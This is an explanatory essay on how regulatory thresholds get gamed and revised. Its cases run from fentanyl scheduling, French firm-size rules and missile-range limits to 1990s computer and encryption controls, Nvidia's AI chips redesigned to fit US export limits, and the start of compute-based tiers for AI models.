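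The supply of fentanyl itself did not fall. US officials said that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China almost stopped after May 2019. Chinese suppliers increasingly sold precursors instead, and criminal groups in Mexico used them to make fentanyl and smuggled it into the United States. US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. A control can therefore eliminate most of the variants it targets while the harm continues from a drug that was already illegal. The rise in deaths does not show that class-wide control made matters worse, because the pandemic and other causes contributed to it.

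Nitazenes also spread in these years. They serve the same purpose as fentanyl but belong to a different chemical family, so class-wide fentanyl controls do not cover them. China controlled nitazenes as a class in July 2025, while the CND was still adding them to its schedules individually. Some traffickers now mix opioids with sedatives such as xylazine and medetomidine, which are neither opioids nor fentanyl precursors. At the CND's session in March 2026, the United States called the international scheduling system "inadequate" against such changes, according to CND Blog's *plenary wednesday morning session 2* (2026).

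Scientists also objected that the US order made the chemicals it covered harder to study. Studying a Schedule I drug requires a special DEA registration and strict security, and the order imposed these requirements on the whole class before anyone had tested most of its members. Early government tests found that some had little or no opioid effect, and at least one appeared to block opioids, much as the overdose treatment naloxone does. Such a chemical might lead to a useful medicine.

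In 2021 the Biden administration proposed making the class-wide control permanent and adding a quicker way to remove substances that proved harmless. Congress instead extended the temporary order several times, then passed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law on 16 July 2025. The act makes the control permanent and simplifies registration for some researchers, but omits the quicker removal process. Civil rights groups had objected that people could face long mandatory sentences over a substance that had never been shown to be dangerous.

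## Why products gather just under a numerical limit

Drug makers had to find a new chemical each time governments listed the old one. When a control list sets a numerical limit instead, such as on a missile's range or a computer's speed, a producer may only need to make the same product slightly weaker. Missile makers have often designed export versions just below the limit. The limits on computers and encryption had a different problem, because ordinary products soon exceeded them.

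### A worked example

Suppose a maker earns €10 for each point of a machine's performance, and any machine that scores 100 or more needs licences and paperwork costing €200. A maker whose best design scores 100 earns €1,000 and keeps €800 after those costs. It would keep €990 if it lowered the score to 99.

A maker that could reach 110 is in the same position, since €1,100 minus €200 is €900. The better machine has to score 119 to earn as much as one that scores 99, so every maker whose best design falls between 100 and 118 earns more by selling a machine that scores 99. A chart of the machines on sale would have a spike at 99 and a gap just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

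The gap appears because crossing the limit triggers the whole cost at once. If the duties cost €5 for each point above 99, a maker would still gain €5 from every extra point and would have no reason to stop. Export controls are hard to make gradual in this way because an item either needs a licence or doesn't. The CWC spreads the burden a little for Schedule 2 plants by setting a higher threshold for inspections than for declarations.

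A limit may still be working when products bunch just under it. In the example, a machine that would have scored 118 now scores 99, and if performance is what makes it dangerous, the limit has made it somewhat less dangerous. Bunching becomes boundary-gaming if the score falls but the danger hardly does, for instance because the buyer can easily restore the lost performance.

### Rules and standards

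Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by whether a law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it allows. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because officials have to work out the right answer beforehand, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because drivers and judges have to work it out in each case. A rule is therefore often the better choice for something that happens thousands of times a year, such as exporting a computer. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

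But a limit that is easy to look up also helps anyone who wants to stay just under it. The maker in the example can aim for 99 because it knows exactly where the duties start. If the law covered any machine "powerful enough to be dangerous", no score would be clearly exempt, and a cautious maker might stay far below the likely limit or ask for a licence anyway. The CWC's general purpose criterion works this way, since no amount of a poison is automatically lawful to hold. Standards also have a weakness, because a company can argue about what was reasonable in its case and usually knows more about its product than officials do.

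### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured bunching most carefully in tax and labour law. In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

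They explained it with a more general version of the example above. A firm with *n* employees, a wage *w* and a manager of ability *α* earns:

- *αf(n)* − *wn*, if it has 49 employees or fewer
- *αf(n)* − *τwn* − *F*, if it has more

Here *f(n)* is what the workforce produces, *F* is a fixed cost of the duties, and *τ* is a number above 1 that raises the cost of every worker. Somewhat more able managers stop at 49 employees, while the most able accept the duties and grow. In one illustrative calculation, a 1 per cent rise in labour costs and a small fixed cost left no firms with between 50 and about 60 employees.

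The actual gap is less sharp. The bulge begins at around 46 employees, and some firms have 50 or 51, which Garicano and colleagues attribute mainly to imprecise measurement. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and reduced French output by 3.4 per cent, largely because wages could not fall to compensate.

However, many of the firms that declared 49 employees actually had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, which are harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their headcount jumped from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent at the threshold. A false headcount on the tax form carried little risk, yet it was often the only figure that a trade union could look up. Around 25 per cent of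 firms that declared 49 employees had a works council or were trying to elect one, compared with about 60 per cent of firms that declared a number just above the threshold.

This weakens the estimate of lost output, which assumes that firms obeyed the law and stayed small to avoid its costs. Garicano and colleagues noticed that the jump was less clear in payroll data, but argued that their estimate rested mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. Either way, the incentive was strong enough to change what thousands of firms reported. A regulator who sees only declared figures cannot tell whether a firm stayed small or under-reported its size.

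### A simulation of vague and precise rules

Governments rarely apply a vague and a precise version of the same law to similar firms, so it is hard to test in a real industry whether precision itself causes bunching. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) used a computer simulation instead. In each run, 80 simulated firms chose repeatedly among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned from their own profits and copied successful rivals. Under vague rules, 36.7% of firms were just inside the legal limit, compared with 41.1% under precise, machine-readable rules.

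A regulator that adjusted the limit and the number of audits when it saw harm or bunching lowered this share by only 0.002, too little to distinguish from chance. A regulator that varied its audits at random and also checked how much harm firms were causing, even when they were inside the limit, lowered it by 0.032 without increasing the expected number of audits. The harm checks did more to limit harm than the randomness did. Removing them raised average harm from 0.177 to 0.197 on the simulation's scale, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179.

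All of these data are synthetic. The costs and profits of each strategy are invented, and strategies near the edge are cheap by design, so the simulation partly assumes the behaviour it produces. The "precise" rules also let firms adjust faster and copy one another more easily. When only the measurement became more precise, the share was 0.376, hardly more than under vague rules. The results help show how bunching could arise and which remedies are worth trying, but they don't estimate its size in any real market.

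### Missiles advertised at 280 or 290 kilometres

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) set Category I's payload limit at 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much, and its range limit at 300 kilometres because that distance would matter even in a small theatre of war. The less strict Category II includes complete missiles that reach 300 kilometres with a lighter payload, according to the MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime*. A missile with a range under 300 kilometres is therefore generally not covered by either category's entries for complete missiles, though its parts may still be listed.

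Sellers know these limits. Rosoboronexport's *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a sales page from Russia's state arms exporter, advertises a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just below both. The version Russia keeps for itself can fly 400 to 500 kilometres, according to *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The military affairs site Quwa reports a similar difference for a Chinese anti-ship missile. French makers also offered a shorter-range cruise missile, the Black Shaheen, described in CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP*.

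| Export missile | Seller | Stated export range | Range of the version kept at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | Russia | 280 km | 400–500 km |
| CM-302 | China | 280 km | 460–500 km |
| Black Shaheen | France | 290 km | Up to 550 km |

If the stated ranges are right, the limit had an effect, because foreign buyers got missiles with little more than half the range of the originals. But sometimes the lost range is easy to restore. Russia and India advertised a range of 290 kilometres for their jointly made BrahMos cruise missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), by the missile researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quotes a senior Russian defence official who was "not keen" on selling the missile to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range. India joined the MTCR in 2016 and tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres the following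 year, which suggests that the earlier figure was set more by the limit than by engineering constraints.

### Trading range against payload

Most missiles fly farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could understate a missile's range by quoting it with a very heavy one. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) deals with this by covering any missile "capable of" carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever warhead the seller has fitted. It also tells governments to consider the ability to trade range against payload when they review an export.

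CSIS's *DF-11* gives China's M-11 missile a range of 280 to 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 to 800 kilograms. If it can carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, it can probably carry 500 kilograms for more than 300. The United States imposed sanctions over M-11 shipments to Pakistan in 1991 and 1993, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes that these did not stop the transfers. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", meaning how far they could carry a 500-kilogram payload, and the United States lifted the second round of sanctions.

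### The Black Shaheen dispute

In the late 1990s France agreed to sell the Black Shaheen to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Before the sale, Barrie reported in *Flight International* that some MTCR members feared it would break the guidelines "at least in spirit". Britain had already rejected a British company's rival design because its range would be too easy to increase, and approved it only after changes.

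The sale went ahead after an argument about how to measure the missile's range. A jet-powered missile uses less fuel in the thin air at high altitude than near the ground. France and Britain, which had developed the parent missile together, calculated the range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. The United States calculated it at altitude and got more than 400, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (2020).

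In 2002 the members agreed on a definition of range that followed the American view. Governments must now calculate range assuming a full load of fuel and the most fuel-efficient height and speed. They must also ignore outside constraints, such as operating restrictions or the reach of a data link, so a seller cannot lower the calculated range by promising that the buyer will fly the missile low.

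The new definition did not end such sales. Lewis concluded from trade reports and a photograph that Britain had agreed to sell the same family of missile to Saudi Arabia in about 2009, although neither government had confirmed it. CSIS now lists Saudi Arabia as an owner of the missile. Outsiders also had trouble checking the parent missile's range. Lewis found in *More Saudi/Storm Shadow/MTCR* that the maker said only that the range exceeded 250 kilometres, while a French Senate document gave a maximum of 400 and US intelligence gave 480. Even a precise limit depends on someone being able to measure the product, and here the seller had the best data.

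### Drones that the missile limit covers by accident

By the 2010s many armed forces wanted large drones for surveillance and air strikes. Some of these drones were capable enough to fall into Category I, so the presumption of refusal applied to them, even if the buyer already owned fighter aircraft that could carry far more.

The United States tried to persuade the other members to relax the limit, but they could not reach consensus. In July 2020 it changed its own interpretation and began treating some Category I drones as Category II if their top speed was below 800 kilometres an hour, which is slower than most cruise missiles. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), an official's account, presents this as a national way of applying the presumption of denial, so the regime's text stayed the same. In September 2025 the United States went further and said it would review drone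 export requests much as it reviews those for manned fighter aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

Supporters of the change point to competition from non-members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* cites press and expert reports that China and the UAE had exported Category I drones, though a UAE official denied that the country made or sold any. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called the 2020 revision welcome but insufficient, because many of the conditions of 1987 no longer exist. Critics say a buyer could convert some drones into cruise missiles or reuse their technology. They also worry that if one member reinterprets the guidelines alone, others will do the same for their own products.

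Sellers designed missiles to stay under the missile limit and argued over how to measure them. With the later rise of drones, the limit came to cover a large class of aircraft that its drafters had hardly considered. It still affects what buyers can get, since sellers often don't export their best missiles.

### Computer limits that ordinary machines passed

In the 1990s the United States and its allies controlled computers by theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They were worried about fast machines that could help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Washington sorted countries into groups, and the most contested group included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The government kept raising the speed at which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer there:

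| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in little more than six years because processors had become much faster and companies everywhere were selling computers that had recently counted as exceptional, not because the dangerous uses had become 27 times more demanding. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its Power Mac G4 desktop computer because the US government classed it as a weapon. The government had announced a higher limit that July, but a 1997 law delayed part of the change for 180 days while Congress considered it.

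In a 1995 study of these controls for the US government, Seymour Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether a limit could work. They compared the fastest computers that were too common to control with the slowest that could do important military work. A limit makes sense only between the two. Once shops sell computers fast enough for the military work, no limit can separate the dangerous computers from the ordinary ones.

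Measuring one machine at a time also became less useful. Some customers could buy a computer below the limit and add processors later. By the late 1990s researchers were also linking cheap computers into clusters that could exceed the limit even though no single computer in them did. In December 2000 the US General Accounting Office told Congress that the system for controlling these exports was ineffective.

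In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure the Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December. It counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives ordinary processors a third of the weight of vector processors, a type common in specialised supercomputers. It was meant to separate supercomputers from large numbers of business machines. The new measure was better, but processors kept getting faster, and by the end of 2017 the members had raised the limit from its initial 0.75 weighted teraflops to 29. Later US limits on AI chips use different measures, partly because these chips do much of their work at lower precision.

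Computers exceeded the limits mainly because they kept getting faster. Buyers could also exceed the limits by adding processors after a sale, and some probably did this to avoid the controls, but most clusters were built because they were a cheap way to do science. Manufacturers usually had more to gain by waiting a few months for a higher limit than by designing a slower computer.

### Encryption keys short enough to export

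The United States had its own key-length limit before the Wassenaar members set one in 1998. From 1992 it offered quick export approval for mass-market software that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so nobody could try every value of a 128-bit key.

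American companies responded by selling two versions of the same product. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. This is a clear case of bunching, since the export versions sat exactly at the limit. But it was not boundary-gaming, because those versions lacked the strength that the government wanted to keep from foreigners.

Others got around the export rules without shortening their keys. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which were exempt from the rules, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Lotus reached a compromise with the government under which the export version of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the US National Security Agency. The agency then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

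Faster computers soon made the limits untenable. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. That December the Wassenaar members set their general limit at 56 bits. Foreign companies were ready to sell stronger products to the businesses that wanted them, and the United States removed most of its restrictions in January 2000. While the limits were in force, most ways around them left the key length unchanged.

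The weakened products caused harm long after the limits ended. To let American and foreign versions communicate, programmers had built "export" modes into the protocols that protect web traffic, and many servers and browsers still supported them 15 years later. In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK flaw, which let an attacker force some connections between browsers and websites to use export-strength keys. These were 512-bit keys of a different type, which must be much longer to be equally strong, and breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing. The Logjam flaw followed in May and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. In March 2016 a third team disclosed DROWN, an attack that used another leftover export mode to read traffic protected by modern encryption. About a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable to it.

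## AI chips designed to US export limits

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has repeatedly redesigned its best ones for China to fall just below the current limit, and the US government has repeatedly changed the limit. This deliberate redesign differs from the 1990s, when ordinary computers soon overtook the limits on computer exports.

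### The limit on link speed

The controls began on 26 August 2022, when the US government sent Nvidia a letter saying it needed a licence to send its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China or Russia. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a general rule. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

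Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, and slow links leave the chips idle. The A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so the government had based the limit on an existing product. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to lower one of the two figures to avoid the requirement.

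In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's full processing performance and a link speed of 400 GB/s. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. In March 2023 Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with the link speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 needed no licence, even though its processing score was more than three times the limit.

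### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the rule dropped link speed and added a measure called performance density, so that buyers could not get around the control by combining many smaller chips.

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both 296 × 8 and 148 × 16 equal 2,368. Chips often work half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the score is often the same at different lengths. If the results differ, the highest one counts, so a maker cannot lower the score by quoting a different length. The score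 excludes the speed gained by skipping zeros, which often doubles the advertised figure.

Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a score of 1,936 and an area of 294 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.6.

BIS used the two measures to create three levels of control for data-centre chips going to China. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily gives the exact limits for the middle level:

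| What the exporter had to do | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Performance of 4,800 or more, or performance of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Notify BIS before exporting | Performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or performance of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
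| Neither | Anything lower |

Exporters of chips in the middle level had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and could ship unless officials told them to apply for a licence.

Density matters because a limit on performance alone would let a buyer link together many small, efficient chips. With a density limit as well, a freely exportable chip either has very low performance or uses a lot of silicon for the computing it does. A buyer can still build a large system, but it will need more chips, space and electricity.

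The lower limits did not apply to gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* notes that the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti had the same performance score as the L4 but could go to China freely. Officials said they would judge a card's purpose by its technical characteristics, so a company could not exempt a data-centre card by selling it as a gaming product. The 4,800 limit did apply to gaming cards, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it with a score of 5,280. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a score of about 4,700.

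BIS published the rule in October 2023 and planned to apply it from mid-November. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately, so Nvidia could no longer export the A800 and H800 without a licence.

### Three chips and the limits they stay under

By November 2023, details had emerged of three more Nvidia chips for China. Tom's Hardware gives their scores:

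| Chip | Performance | Density | Limit that kept it out of the notification level |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400, which it misses by 1.3 per cent |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2, which it misses by 2.2 per cent |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600, which it misses by 3.5 per cent |

The H20's performance is above 1,600, so its density must also stay below 3.2, and it clears that limit by a wider margin than the 2,400 performance limit. The L20's performance is far below 2,400, but its density is close to 3.2. The L2 is much denser than the other two, but its performance is below 1,600, so the density limit does not apply. None of the three reaches the density of 5.92 that would have required a licence.

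The L20 and the L4 have almost the same performance, but the L4 needed a licence because it is about half the size, which gives it a higher performance density. The H20 is more powerful than the L4 but needed neither a licence nor a notice. Its performance density is low because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the processing performance removed. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the processing score of one H100.

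Sending a notice takes little effort, yet all three chips stay below the middle level. This is probably because officials could respond to a notice by requiring a licence, and a customer planning a data centre would not want to depend on their decision.

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned companies in December 2023 about redesigning chips to fit a particular limit. If such a chip enabled Chinese customers to do AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 went on sale in China in 2024, and the US government did not restrict it until April 2025.

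### A clear test or the wrong property

Nvidia argues that it built what the rules allowed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2023 that the company was working closely with the US government to make products that complied. According to Tom's Hardware, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on his blog that it was "laughable" to suggest Nvidia was trying to trick the government, because the company had too much to lose. BIS had also held a public briefing with a chart that let companies check whether they could ship a chip.

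Critics mostly accept that the chips were legal to sell when Nvidia introduced them, but argue that the government measured the wrong thing. BIS made a similar criticism of its own 2022 rule, saying in 2023 that chips below its limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800 and H800 are fairly clear cases of boundary-gaming because they kept their processing performance and lost only some link speed.

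The H20 has about 85 per cent less processing performance than the H100, so the 2023 rule did reduce the performance it measured. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argued in April 2025 that the rule overlooked inference, the running of a model after training. To generate each word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 GB/s from memory, compared with about 3,350 for the H100, and the Institute for Progress estimated that it was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20 also has a link speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice that of the H800, because BIS had dropped the limit on link speed.

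Companies had also come to use inference to develop models, both to produce training data and to have models attempt problems during training. Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. A limit suited to the training methods of 2022 had therefore become less relevant by 2025. The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to add memory speed to its two existing measures, or to control any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of fast memory that already needed a licence when sold separately.

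### How the United States stopped and resumed H20 sales

The dispute became urgent because three large Chinese technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had by the Institute for Progress's account ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. The institute argued that BIS could stop these sales without a new list entry, because a catch-all rule already restricted exports of chips, even less advanced ones, for use in Chinese supercomputers. By its calculation, a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer, so the three buyers would have had to spread the chips over almost 500 sites to stay within the rule.

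This was strong circumstantial evidence, though not proof of what the buyers planned. The Institute for Progress also inferred from Tencent's published work that the company had probably already built such a supercomputer.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

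In July the government reversed course and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, argued that it was better for Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology than to turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the reversal led to few sales.

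The government's April letter added a limit of 1,400 GB/s on memory speed, and within months Nvidia had prepared another chip to meet it, the RTX 6000D. Press reports in August 2025 gave the chip's memory speed as 1,398 GB/s. In September Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying it.

### A limit that fits the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. H200 exports to China still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse. The change covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory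 speed below 6,500 GB/s.

The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and the MI325X from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Their published specifications show how closely the limits fit existing products:

| | Total processing performance | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |

In this case the government set a limit just above chips that companies were already selling. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher likewise described the rule as "relatively narrowly tailored" to the two products (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*).

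BIS also made it harder to design another chip to fit the limit. The new policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each model, the total processing performance a company ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. Applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

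The laboratory tests address a problem governments had in assessing the range of export missiles, which was that the seller had the best data. Testing also brings the chips into the United States on their way from factories in Asia, and the government announced a 25 per cent tariff on such imports at the same time.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that allowing the sales to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule requires exporters to show that these sales will not delay any American order. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that BIS therefore could not honestly approve a single H200 licence while American demand far exceeded supply, according to Mortlock and colleagues.

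BIS approved many AI chips for export to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026. The records cover licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Under a case-by-case policy, the number of chips approved depends heavily on how officials apply the policy, so it is hard to predict from the performance limits.

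### Counting the computing power in a data centre

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in another country over the internet or by buying them through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that companies headquartered in China have needed licences for these chips since November 2023, wherever their subsidiaries operate. It adds that the guidance removed a doubt that arose when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025.

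The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed rented computing in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the chip controls.

The new test adds up the chips a customer can use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H200s would reach that figure. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit just by dividing the chips between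 buildings.

Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, this test can catch a cluster. But it relies on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and a customer's ownership is harder to check than a chip's speed. The licence requirement also applies if an operator changes how it uses the chips after buying them. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

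The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on to others. Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes no new performance limits for individual chips.

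### Effects on Chinese AI development

The best-known Chinese models of the period were trained on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make better use of the chip's slower links. V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, surprised many American policymakers in early 2025 by performing nearly as well as the best American models. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, and the Institute for Progress blames that delay for giving DeepSeek the means to train its models.

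The controls still seem to have held Chinese companies back. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies would have developed powerful models much faster with full access to American chips. That is plausible, but no one can observe what would have happened without the controls. Smuggling makes their effect even harder to judge, because some Chinese developers used banned chips as well as permitted ones.

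Chinese chip makers could not fill the gap at first. In 2025 the best Huawei chip reportedly had about 60 per cent of the H100's performance at inference. Huawei had also obtained more than two million pieces of advanced silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, in breach of US rules. Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of fast memory after plans to restrict it leaked, almost six months before the restrictions began in December 2024.

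The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei would make chips equivalent to about 390,000 H200s in 2026, and that the January rule's cap would allow exports equivalent to about 900,000. Exports at the cap would have brought the combined supply to more than three times Huawei's output alone, but Chinese companies received far fewer chips than the cap allowed. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

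By then China's own policy was also limiting supply. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the Chinese government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. The government approved H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. It also reports that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the domestic market.

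Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since China was trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. The controls gave Chinese buyers another reason to support domestic suppliers, and US policy changes made Nvidia a less dependable source. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

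## How AI laws and company policies sort models into tiers

Chip controls limit the hardware a developer can buy. Other rules, with their own tiers, apply to the models trained on that hardware. The European Union and three American states sort models by training compute, and the states also sort developers by revenue. AI companies sort their own models by capability, using tests they mostly run themselves. The state laws connect the two systems by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework with capability thresholds.

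### What the compute figures mean

Researchers often estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text or other data it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

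AI laws use thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations. A model trained on about 17 trillion tokens reaches the first with one billion parameters, the second with 100 billion, and the third with one trillion.

### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk".

The Act gives no number for the lower tier, so the Commission supplied one in guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally belongs in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The figure is indicative, so a model above it may fall outside the tier if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile model below it may fall inside.

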